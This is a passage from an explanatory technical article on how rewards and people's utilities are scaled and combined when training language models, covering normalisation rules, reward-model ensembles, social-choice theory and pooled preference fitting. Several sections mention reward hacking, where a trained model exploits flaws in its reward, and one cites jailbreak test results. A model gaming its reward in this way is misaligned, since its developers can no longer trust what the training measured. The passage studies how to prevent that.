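The starting policy still determines how much one reward counts relative to another. Suppose it formats 98 per cent of answers correctly and gets 50 per cent of them right. The standard deviations of the two rewards are then 0.14 and 0.50. Without clipping, good and bad formatting differ by 7.1 standardised points, while right and wrong answers differ by 2. Clipping at −5 reduces the formatting gap to 5.1, which is still more than twice the correctness gap. Developers who don't want formatting to count for more than correctness need to set explicit weights to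 offset this.

Ichihara's team also tried setting the scale with fixed figures from an older translation dataset. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO led to reward hacking, and MO-GRPO scored slightly better. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. They caution that the figures differ between kinds of text, so a reference set from one source may not suit text from another.

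### Weights that follow progress

After putting its rewards on a fixed scale, Xu's team tried to make them contribute equally. At each step, their method compared each reward's weighted mean with the sum of all of them, then adjusted the weights to equalise the shares. Training became unstable. When formatting improved, the weight on the formatting reward fell and the weights on harder goals rose. The model's formatting then got worse, so the weight on that reward rose again. The model's use of an image-search tool collapsed partway through training.

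This is only weak evidence against equalising spreads, because the method equalised means. Adding a constant to a reward changes its share of the total mean without changing which answer is better. Rewards standardised on the starting policy also begin with means near zero, so their shares can be very large or negative. For example, weighted means of 0.10 and −0.05 give shares of 200 and −100 per cent.

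The team replaced this rule with weights that rise when a reward is far from its target or the model does poorly on it, and fall when the reward is strongly correlated with others. Under the correlation rule, two identical rewards that are unrelated to a third each get half their usual weight. In a blind comparison on 100 difficult cases, physicians preferred the new version's answer in 32 cases and the equal-share version's in 15, with 53 ties. The new version made 9 severe errors and the equal-share version made 21. The physicians didn't assess a version with fixed weights, so their verdicts don't show whether adaptive weights are better than well-chosen fixed ones.

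Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a simpler rule to use with GDPO. They measure how much of its possible range each reward has reached on average. If this fraction is *s*, they multiply the reward's stated weight by

(1 − *s*)^γ,

where γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If format has reached 0.95 and correctness 0.40, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.60 when γ is 1, so the weight of correctness relative to format becomes 12 times as large as the stated weights imply.

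The rule corrects a tendency of separate standardising to make almost-mastered goals more valuable. The next table shows how much a single success on a 0-or-1 reward is worth under each method, assuming very large groups and the same success rate on every prompt:

| Success rate | Plain sum | Standardised separately | With the multiplier, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
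| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

Whether the right-hand column is an improvement depends on the goal. Neglecting the last 1 per cent of formatting errors is usually reasonable, but if the reward is for refusing dangerous requests, the last 1 per cent of failures may matter most.

The rule also requires known upper and lower limits for each reward. A correctness check has them, but a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't, so a developer has to set them. If the upper limit is set too high, the reward will look further from its maximum than it is.

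In mathematics experiments, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. On programming tests, it raised the pass rate by up to 2.3 points. The main mathematics comparisons used one training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Training separate policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that differences in scale make reward weights an unreliable way to control trade-offs. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus a failure policy that represents answers that fail on any of them. The policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To generate each token, PRISM adds the reward policies' next-token scores, using chosen weights, and subtracts a multiple of the failure policy's scores.

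Developers can change these mixing weights without retraining the system, for example if they find its answers too cautious. With a weighted sum of rewards, each new balance normally needs a new training run.

Training a separate policy for each reward doesn't by itself remove the hidden weights. In the derivation behind PRISM, each policy is the KL-penalised optimum for its own reward, with probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(η*r*), where η sets the strength of the reward. Multiplying these policies together, each raised to its mixing weight, adds their weighted rewards in the exponent, so doubling one reward would double its influence on the mixture, as in a plain sum. PRISM removes the units by training each policy on advantages standardised within the group.

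On two sets of science questions, Liang's team scored each model on format, accuracy and the share of answers that met both requirements. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the average of these scores was 62.7 per cent with PRISM, 45.0 with GDPO and 41.4 with ordinary GRPO. Much of PRISM's gain came from format. On the harder set of questions, the model followed the format 81 per cent of the time with PRISM and 26 per cent with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33 per cent with PRISM and 28 per cent with GDPO.

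PRISM's gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. For the 1.5B model, the reported averages are 71.3 per cent with PRISM and 63.3 with GDPO, but PRISM's individual scores average only 65.9. For the 3B model, PRISM reached 69.3 per cent, GRPO 68.7 and GDPO 68.0. PRISM also needs more computing power in use, because it runs the model once for each policy at every token.

### Ensembles of reward models

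Developers also combine rewards when they train several reward models to measure the same thing. Such an *ensemble* can reduce the effect of one model's mistakes. But an average is a weighted sum, so a model that scores on a larger scale has more influence. Suppose two models each score answer A 1 point above answer B, and a third scores B 3 points above A. B has the higher average. If the third model's scale is three times too large, dividing its scores by 3 gives A the higher average.

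In their 2017 work on learning from human preferences, a forerunner of RLHF, Paul Christiano and co-authors trained several reward predictors on resampled sets of comparisons. They normalised each predictor separately and then averaged them.

Reward models in an ensemble need only a common unit for their scores to be averaged. Shifting one model's zero on a prompt changes the average score of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The zero matters when developers rank answers by their lowest score in the ensemble to guard against overrated answers. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 0.5. The lowest scores are 0 and 0.5, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, so A wins.

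*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) gives the reward models in an ensemble a common zero by adding a small training penalty, like the one in TRL, that pushes the two scores in each comparison to add up to zero. The noise in the choices still sets each model's unit, so models trained on the same comparisons should have roughly similar units.

"Helping or Herding?" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, the members sometimes made the same mistakes, and changing the zero or unit of their reward scales can't correct an error that every member shares.

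Other ensemble methods are sensitive to the unit even when all the members share it. Thomas Coste and co-authors (2023) tested a score that penalizes answers on which the members disagree. The score is the mean of the members' rewards minus λ times their variance. Suppose answer A has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, answer B has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.2, and λ is 0.5. A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.9. If the developer multiplies every member's rewards by 10, the means are multiplied by 10 and the variances by 100. With the same λ, A now scores −20 and B scores 10, so the preference reverses. The developer can prevent this by also dividing λ by 10.

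## Putting several people's utilities on one scale

When developers add up several people's utilities, the unit they choose for each person determines how much that person counts relative to the others. The same problem arises when they add up rewards during training, where standardising the rewards sets how much helpfulness counts relative to safety.

A person's choices show how far apart that person's utilities are, but not how those utilities compare with anyone else's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, illustrates this with Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea, and Bob, who chooses between beer and vodka. The claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him has no meaning if we have only their utility functions.

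### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that a group has little freedom in how it combines its members' utilities if it accepts three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

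The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with positive weights:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

To see why, we can list each person's expected utility from a lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. Choosing between two lotteries by a fair coin toss gives each person, and the group, the average of their expected utilities from the two. A group utility with both properties must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that never affects a choice.

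Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Suppose two people each feel sure of winning a bet against the other. Both want to bet, but only because at least one of them is wrong, so their shared desire to bet gives the group little reason to want it.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial person would imagine having the same chance of being anyone in the group. But equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities share a unit, so the impartial person has to judge, for example, whether being Alice with coffee is better than being Bob with beer. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Harsanyi assumed everyone would make such judgements in the same way, and that other scholars have often disputed this assumption.

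### One choice under five scales

Suppose two people have these utilities for four options:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 0 |

A developer could add the raw numbers or first rescale each person's utilities by one of these rules:

- *Range normalisation* sets the person's worst option at 0 and the best at 1.
- *Max-mean normalisation*, which *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes, makes the best option exceed the person's average by 1.
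- *Variance normalisation* divides by the standard deviation of the person's utilities across the options.
- *Sum normalisation* makes the person's utilities add up to 1. Here the worst option is first set at 0.

The second column of the next table shows how many of person 2's points count as much as one of person 1's:

| Rule | Exchange rate | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1 | 1 | 95.1 | 100 | C |
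| Max-mean | 71 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.95 | B |
| Range | 100 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | B |
| Variance | 116 | 2.38 | 2.19 | 2.05 | A |
| Sum | 177 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.51 | A |

(D totals 0 in every row.)

C wins when the exchange rate is below 50, B wins between 50 and about 106, and A wins above that. So each rule is a way of choosing Harsanyi's weights, and three of the four options can win depending on the weights.

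Sum normalisation depends on each person's zero as well as the unit. Person 1's preferences could also be represented by the utilities 2, 1.1, 1 and 1. If the developer divided these by their total without first setting the worst at 0, C would beat B by 0.709 to 0.703 and A would fall to 0.39.

Two scales can also represent the same preferences for one person but give different results when several people's utilities are combined. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the results of different policies for allocating donor hearts. They fitted a weight to each goal, such as survival after a transplant or fewer deaths on the waiting list, and optimised a policy for the combined preferences. By that combined measure, the current US policy achieved 0.66 of the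 best result possible in hindsight, and their policy achieved 0.95.

The paper scales a person's weights either to add up to 1 or to have length 1 as a vector, and correctly treats the two versions as the same preference. But developers have to choose one scale before they add several people's weights together, because the choice can change which policy comes out ahead. For example, suppose one person cares only about survival, with weights of 1 and 0 on both scales, and another cares equally about survival and waiting-list deaths, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the first scale and 0.71 and 0.71 on the second. If policy X is 0.10 better than policy Y on survival and 0.27 worse on waiting-list deaths, X's combined score is 0.015 higher than Y's on the first scale and 0.020 lower on the second.

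### The case for range and the case for variance

Economists call the sum of range-normalised utilities *relative utilitarianism*. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. The main axiom they weaken is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which in its original form requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two, so the group cannot consider how strongly people feel.

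Dhillon and Mertens argue that any meaningful comparison between people based on their preferences must violate the original axiom. If one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, judging whose preference is stronger requires looking at how each person ranks A and B against other options. Range normalisation uses each person's best and worst options to do this.

Hibbard (2015) makes a simpler argument, based on democracy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes an AI system that predicts the value, from 0 to 1, that each person would assign to a possible future, and averages these values. Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote". He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding such values, but sees no other way to keep a powerful system from serving one person alone. His final design also applies a curve with diminishing returns to each person's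 values, which gives more influence to people who report low values.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject others' statistical rules and argue that variance normalisation most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". Suppose there are 100 options. One person wants a single option and is indifferent among the rest, while another likes 50 equally and dislikes 50 equally. If two options are picked at random, the first person prefers one to the other 2 per cent of the time, and the second does about half the time. Range normalisation sets the gap between each person's best and worst options to 1, so the second person has more influence overall. Variance normalisation raises the first person's gap to 10 and the second's to 2. The squared difference in utility, averaged over all pairs of options, is then the same for both people.

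This is a reasonable meaning of equal say, but not the only one. A voter might object that someone with a single strong wish has five times as much influence whenever that wish is at issue. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes its author's search, with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, for a principled normalisation. The author considers the search a failure in one sense, because it found no clearly best rule.

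### Options that nobody would choose

Both people in the example rank D last or joint last. Removing D changes the standard deviations to 0.45 for person 1 and 46.0 for person 2. The variance-normalised totals become 2.22 for A, 2.29 for B and 2.17 for C, so B wins instead of A.

Range normalisation gives the same result with or without D, because C is still person 1's worst option and A is still person 2's. But suppose the developer adds option E, which nobody wants. It is worth 0 to person 1 and −100 to person 2. Person 2's range doubles, which halves the gaps between their normalised scores for the other options. The totals become 1.5 for A, 1.075 for B and 1 for C, so A now wins.

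Unrealistic hopes have the same effect as unrealistic fears. Suppose colleagues are choosing where to have lunch, and the list includes moving the office to Paris. Someone who longs to live in Paris will have less say about lunch under either rule. A developer could leave out options that will never happen, but would then have to decide which those are. Weighting the options by how likely the system is to choose them doesn't solve the problem, because the weights would depend on the system's decision. If the system were certain to choose one option, every person's variance would be zero.

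### Misreporting

If people know how a developer will combine their utilities, they may gain by exaggerating. When the developer adds raw numbers, anyone can get the outcome they prefer by multiplying their reported utilities by a million. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) gives this as one reason for normalising, but normalising doesn't remove every incentive to lie.

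Under range normalisation, person 1 could claim that B is worth 0 instead of 0.1. B's total would fall from 1.05 to 0.95, leaving A and C tied at 1. If the developer settled ties with a coin toss, person 1's true expected utility would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Under variance normalisation, A wins when both people are honest. If person 2 claimed to care only about B, B's total would rise to 2.55, ahead of A's 2.38, and person 2 would get an option worth 95 instead of 0.

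These lies work because each person knows what the other will report. Suppose instead that people know only that raising any option's score makes it slightly more likely to win, by the same amount for each option, and makes all the others less likely to win by equal amounts. A person's expected gain is then proportional to the covariance between their reported scores and their true utilities.

If the variance of the reports is fixed, their covariance with the true utilities is largest when the reports rise in exact proportion to those utilities, so honesty is the best strategy. If reports must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best strategy is to give 1 to every option better than average and 0 to every option worse than average. Range normalisation then becomes approval voting, in which people approve or reject each option. An agent that could alter its own preferences would have a reason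 to make them all-or-nothing in the same way.

This is a good argument for variance normalisation when nobody can predict the result, but it is weaker in most real decisions, where people know which options could win and can concentrate their scores on those. Range normalisation may also still work well when people exaggerate, since approval voting is a respectable method.

### People with more at stake

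Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a person who would find it inconvenient to wear a mask and another who would become severely ill if the first person didn't wear one. Most people would give the illness more weight. But if the only options are wearing the mask and not wearing it, range, variance and sum normalisation all produce a tie, because each rule makes the gap between the better and worse options the same size for both people. (For sum normalisation, this assumes that each person's worse option is set at 0.)

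Adding options can break the tie, for example options that are worse for the first person than wearing a mask. But the method still measures each preference against the person's own other preferences, so someone with mild preferences about everything gets as much influence as someone with much to lose. A person who is indifferent to all the options has no influence, but gains full influence by developing the slightest preference.

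Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that comparing people's preferences needs a further normative justification, which utility theory alone can't provide. They don't claim that such comparisons are impossible. In the mask case, the justification would be a judgement about how bad illness is compared with inconvenience. A developer who uses range normalisation also makes a moral judgement that the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes should count equally.

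They propose that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system instead of maximising a combined utility. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a way to weigh everyone's preferences. Negotiation needs no common scale, but its result may depend on bargaining power, so using negotiation requires a separate justification.

### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

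In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that doesn't depend on anyone's unit. It selects the option with the largest product of people's gains over a default outcome, which is what happens if they fail to agree:

(*U*₁ − *d*₁)(*U*₂ − *d*₂).

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the default's utilities for person 1 and person 2. Multiplying all of person 2's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same option wins. Suppose the default is D, which both people value at 0. A and C give products of 0, because each is worth 0 to one of the people, and B wins with 0.1 × 95 = 9.5.

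The Nash product, unlike the sum, needs a zero point for each person's utility. Suppose person 1 threatens to make person 2 20 points worse off if they don't agree. The default is now worth −20 to person 2, and the products become 20 for A, 11.5 for B and 0 for C. Person 1 gets A just by being able to make this threat. Someone who could take away everything another person owned would get an even better bargain, because whatever the victim kept would count as a gain from cooperation.

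A developer could avoid this by choosing a default that doesn't depend on threats, such as the status quo, but this would favour people who are already well off. The sum doesn't reward threats in this way, because it doesn't depend on anyone's zero.

The product also violates Harsanyi's second condition. A lottery that gives A with probability 4/9 and otherwise B has an expected utility of 0.5 for person 1 and 52.8 for person 2. The product of these is 26.4, which is higher than the product for either A or B. A group that maximises expected utility can't prefer a lottery to all of its results, because the lottery's value is an average of theirs. People who care about fairness may accept this violation, since the lottery gives both people a chance of a good result.

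### Rankings and the limits of avoiding comparison

A developer could avoid both units and zeros by using only people's rankings. Under the Borda count, each person gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it and half a point for every option they tie with it. In the example, A gets 3.5 points, B gets 4, C gets 3.5 and D gets 1. Any increasing transformation of either person's utilities leaves these scores unchanged. However, the scores would also be the same if person 1 valued B at 0.9 instead of 0.1.

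Arrow proved around 1950 that every method based on rankings has a serious limitation. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

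Majority voting can produce circular preferences. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Borda count avoids such circles but violates the second condition, because adding or removing a third option can change the order of two others.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that having full utility functions instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem if nobody may compare one person's utilities with another's. He distinguished comparisons of *levels*, such as whether Alice is better off than Bob, from comparisons of *differences*, such as whether Alice would gain more than Bob would lose. Different rules need different comparisons:

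| Rule | Comparison it needs | Change of scale that never alters the result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Differences | The same positive multiplier for everyone, and any constant for each person |
| Best result for the worst-off person | Levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone |
| Highest Nash product | Gains from a default | A separate positive multiplier for each person, once the zeros are set |
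| Highest Borda count | None | A separate increasing transformation for each person |

Range and variance normalisation also ignore each person's original zero and unit, so they appear to need no comparisons between people. They replace the original unit with one derived from the available options, which violates Arrow's second condition. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and isn't dictatorial violates this condition and can be manipulated by lying.

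### Agents trained under moral uncertainty

An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem, with theories in place of people. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple agents to combine two theories. The utilitarian theory counted all harm, and the deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. Each theory had a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. Because the theories' scores had no common unit, they didn't just weight the scores by credence and add them.

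Ecoffet and Lehman compared two voting rules for agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless somebody intervenes. In *variance voting*, they normalised each moral theory's expected future scores and added them, weighting each theory's scores by the credence in that theory. In *Nash voting*, which is unrelated to the Nash product, they gave each theory a limited supply of votes and trained a voting policy to use them to get the best result for that theory.

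One version offered three actions. The scores below are for ten people on the track:

| Theory | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a compromise, and variance voting chose it when the credences were close. For this single decision with equal credences, the normalised scores add up to −1.08 for diverting, −2.48 for doing nothing and −2.60 for pushing. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, because each theory's whole budget went to the action it ranked highest, so the action backed by the theory with the higher credence won.

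The number of people at risk also had no effect on Nash voting when the agent faced only one dilemma. The number mattered when the agent faced two in a row, because saving votes for a more serious case could then be worthwhile. It affected variance voting even in a single dilemma, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the agent might meet. If they had normalised every two-action decision separately, a choice involving a hundred lives would have counted the same as one involving two.

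Variance voting did worse when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, which scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but adding it changed the agent's choice in many cases from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. For example, with five people on the main track and one on the side track, diverting scores 4 points higher than doing nothing under the utilitarian theory and 1 point lower under the deontological theory. Without the doomsday action, the gap is 2 standard deviations under each theory. Adding the action shrinks the gap to 0.03 standard deviations under the utilitarian theory and 0.22 under the deontological one. An agent with a utilitarian credence of 60 per cent would therefore divert the trolley without the doomsday action available, but do nothing with it available.

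The doomsday action didn't affect Nash voting, but training with Nash voting was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman note that developers could simply delete an action that is worst under every theory, but they see no obvious way to extend this to more complex cases. They don't recommend one rule over the other. Their experiments show that the choice of voting rule can change what a trained agent does, but not how often such reversals would happen in practice, because the environments are tiny and they chose the scores themselves.

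### Policies chosen by rank

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use rankings to choose a policy for people with different reward functions. They object to adding the rewards because the result depends on each person's arbitrary unit. There are too many possible policies to rank one by one, so they represent each policy as a point in a geometric space, whose coordinates show how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's rank for each person is the fraction of the space's volume that contains policies the person likes less. This rank doesn't change if the person's rewards are all multiplied by the same positive number or if a constant is added to them.

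Their *max-quantile* rule chooses the policy that makes the lowest of these fractions as high as possible. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, and one person wants A while the other wants B. A policy that takes A 70 per cent of the time is better than 70 per cent of policies for the first person and 30 per cent for the second. The max-quantile rule takes each action half the time, whatever units the rewards have. Alamdari's team proves that, however many people there are, at least one policy is better than 37 per cent or more of policies for each person.

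They tested their rules in a simulation where an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. Each simulated person cared about some of the warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's accident penalties by a random factor. They then measured how well each person did on a scale from that person's worst policy (0) to the best (1). In the table, a lower Gini index means a more equal result, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the people's scores:

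| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When five people each cared about a different warehouse, the highest-total rule almost ignored one person. This is good evidence that arbitrary differences in scale can distort a sum, but weaker evidence for using volumes, because the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative of range-normalising the rewards and then adding them. Both measures of success also use range-normalised scores. If the larger penalties had reflected greater harm, favouring the people who suffered it might have been right.

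The volume rules also depend on which actions are available. Suppose the system in the two-action example gains a third action, worth 0 to the first person and −10 to the second. Each person still values their favourite at 1 and the other original action at 0. Many of the new policies are very bad for the second person, so almost any mixture of A and B now ranks high for that person. The max-quantile policy never takes the new action, but it now takes A 77 per cent of the time instead of 50.

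## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

RLHF developers seldom apply any of these rules deliberately. They usually pool everyone's comparisons without labelling who made each one, then fit a single Bradley–Terry model. This also combines people's utilities, and it implicitly normalises them because the sigmoid caps how much a strong preference can count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a hidden social welfare function and notes that DPO inherits it.

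### A weak majority against a strong minority

Suppose X is better than Y by 0.3 for 60 per cent of people, and Y is better than X by 0.6 for the other 40 per cent. Y has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06. Everyone has the same response sharpness *k*. The table shows how often people choose X:

| *k* | The 60% | The 40% | Everyone | Higher fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
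| 1 | 57.4% | 35.4% | 48.6% | Y |
| 4.4 | 78.9% | 6.7% | 50.0% | Tie |
| 10 | 95.3% | 0.2% | 57.3% | X |

At *k* = 1, the sigmoid is almost straight over these gaps, so the minority's preference, which is twice as strong as the majority's, moves the minority's choices about twice as far from 50 per cent (14.6 points against 7.4). At *k* = 10, the distances are 49.8 and 45.3 points. The stronger preference now counts for only a tenth more per person, so the fitted reward model favours the larger group's option.

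The rows differ only in the scale linking utility to choice. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 10 while *k* stays at 1 would cause the same reversal, even though a common multiplier never changes which option has the highest total utility.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. In its example, 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. If *k* is 1 and the majority's gap is 1, the majority's choices alone give their preferred option 0.7 × 73.1 = 51.2 per cent of all choices, so it wins no matter how strongly the minority prefers the other.

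### Average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, which is a form of the Borda count. The result assumes that every pair appears equally often in the data. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its win rates in the data. The predicted total rises with the response's reward, so a response that wins more often on average must get a higher reward.

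Suppose two groups have these utilities for three responses, and *k* is 10:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average win rate | 59.9% | 69.9% | 20.2% |

People choose X over Y 59.6 per cent of the time, but Y gets the highest reward because nearly everyone prefers it to Z. Here the reward model's ranking agrees with average utility. If developers never sampled Z, X would get a higher reward than Y, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y would have changed.

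The Borda count also implies a kind of normalisation. If people choose without noise, the fit ranks responses as if it had converted each person's utilities to percentiles among all the responses and then averaged the percentiles across people. Someone's favourite gets the same top percentile whether they like it slightly more than the rest or vastly more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward model therefore discourages the topic, although low-income applicants lose far more from this than the others gain. But they note that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

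They prove that the fit does rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. This condition is demanding because some responses divide people much more than others. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

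Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each response, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, hiding whether annotators had judged each pair for helpfulness or harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. One distributional model preferred it for 32.1 per cent, but this fell to 13.4 per cent when each answer was scored by the first percentile of its distribution. The distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit came from the cautious scoring rule, and choosing that rule means deciding how much the worst judgement of an answer should count.

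### Consistency as a hidden weight

People also differ in how consistently they choose, and pooling their choices gives more influence to the more consistent people. Suppose one person prefers A by 0.5 and another prefers B by 1. If both have a consistency *k* of 1, A wins 44.6 per cent of their combined choices. If the first person's *k* is 4, A wins 57.5 per cent. For small utility gaps, a person's influence on the fit is roughly proportional to the gap multiplied by *k*.

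This gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Someone who would honestly choose X over Y 60 per cent of the time can move the average five times as far by choosing X every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward misreporting.

Giving less weight to careless annotators is often sensible. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets each annotator's sharpness as commitment to the task, from 1 for the ideal annotator to 0 for one who labels at random. But an annotator may also be consistent because they read the language fluently or always pick the longer answer, and neither makes their interests more important.

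Some methods give more weight to annotators who answer consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's contribution to training by a reliability score, based partly on whether their answers stay the same over time and under different framings. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one correct answer, and estimates those answers and reliability together. Under that assumption, a person with unusual values can look unreliable even if they never contradict themselves.

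There is only indirect evidence that consistent annotators outweigh others in real preference data. Xing found the sixfold differences in sensitivity in perceptual judgements. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) provides more direct evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a slope and an offset that convert a shared reward model's score into that person's rating, moving uncertain estimates towards the population average.

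This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6 per cent. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3 per cent because a positive affine change to each person's scores preserves their order. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which cancel when one person compares two answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence for differences in people's zeros than in their units. A low slope could mean that the person uses a narrow part of the scale or that the shared model predicts their tastes badly. Neither explanation shows how consistently that person would choose between two answers, or how much they would influence a pooled fit.

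*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested other ways of handling disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers on five-point scales. Ratings of the same answer differed by at least one point in 85.3 per cent of cases. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on majority verdicts, and five-point ratings reduced it about 22 per cent more than binary ones. Discarding disagreement and the strength of people's judgements can therefore change the trained model. However, part of the first result may be due to extra training examples, since each answer had about three ratings and the model trained on all of them.

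Ali and colleagues also found that men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Men may object to less, or they may use the scale differently, but we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be for people on average. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sharpness *k* (which they write β). The *distortion* of a training method is the largest possible value of

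(highest achievable average utility)/(average utility of the trained policy),

over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half the utility they might have had.

Some loss is unavoidable because different populations can produce identical data. Let *k* be 10, and suppose 4.76 per cent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences for A balance the many weak ones against it, so every pair of responses splits the choices 50–50. A's average utility is 0.0476, five times that of any other response, but the comparisons can't be used to identify A. If there are many responses, guessing will nearly always miss it.

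For methods that see one comparison from each person, Gölz and colleagues prove that none can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (*k*/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

when there are many responses. *D* is the sigmoid's slope at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with utility, *D* would be 1 and nothing need be lost.

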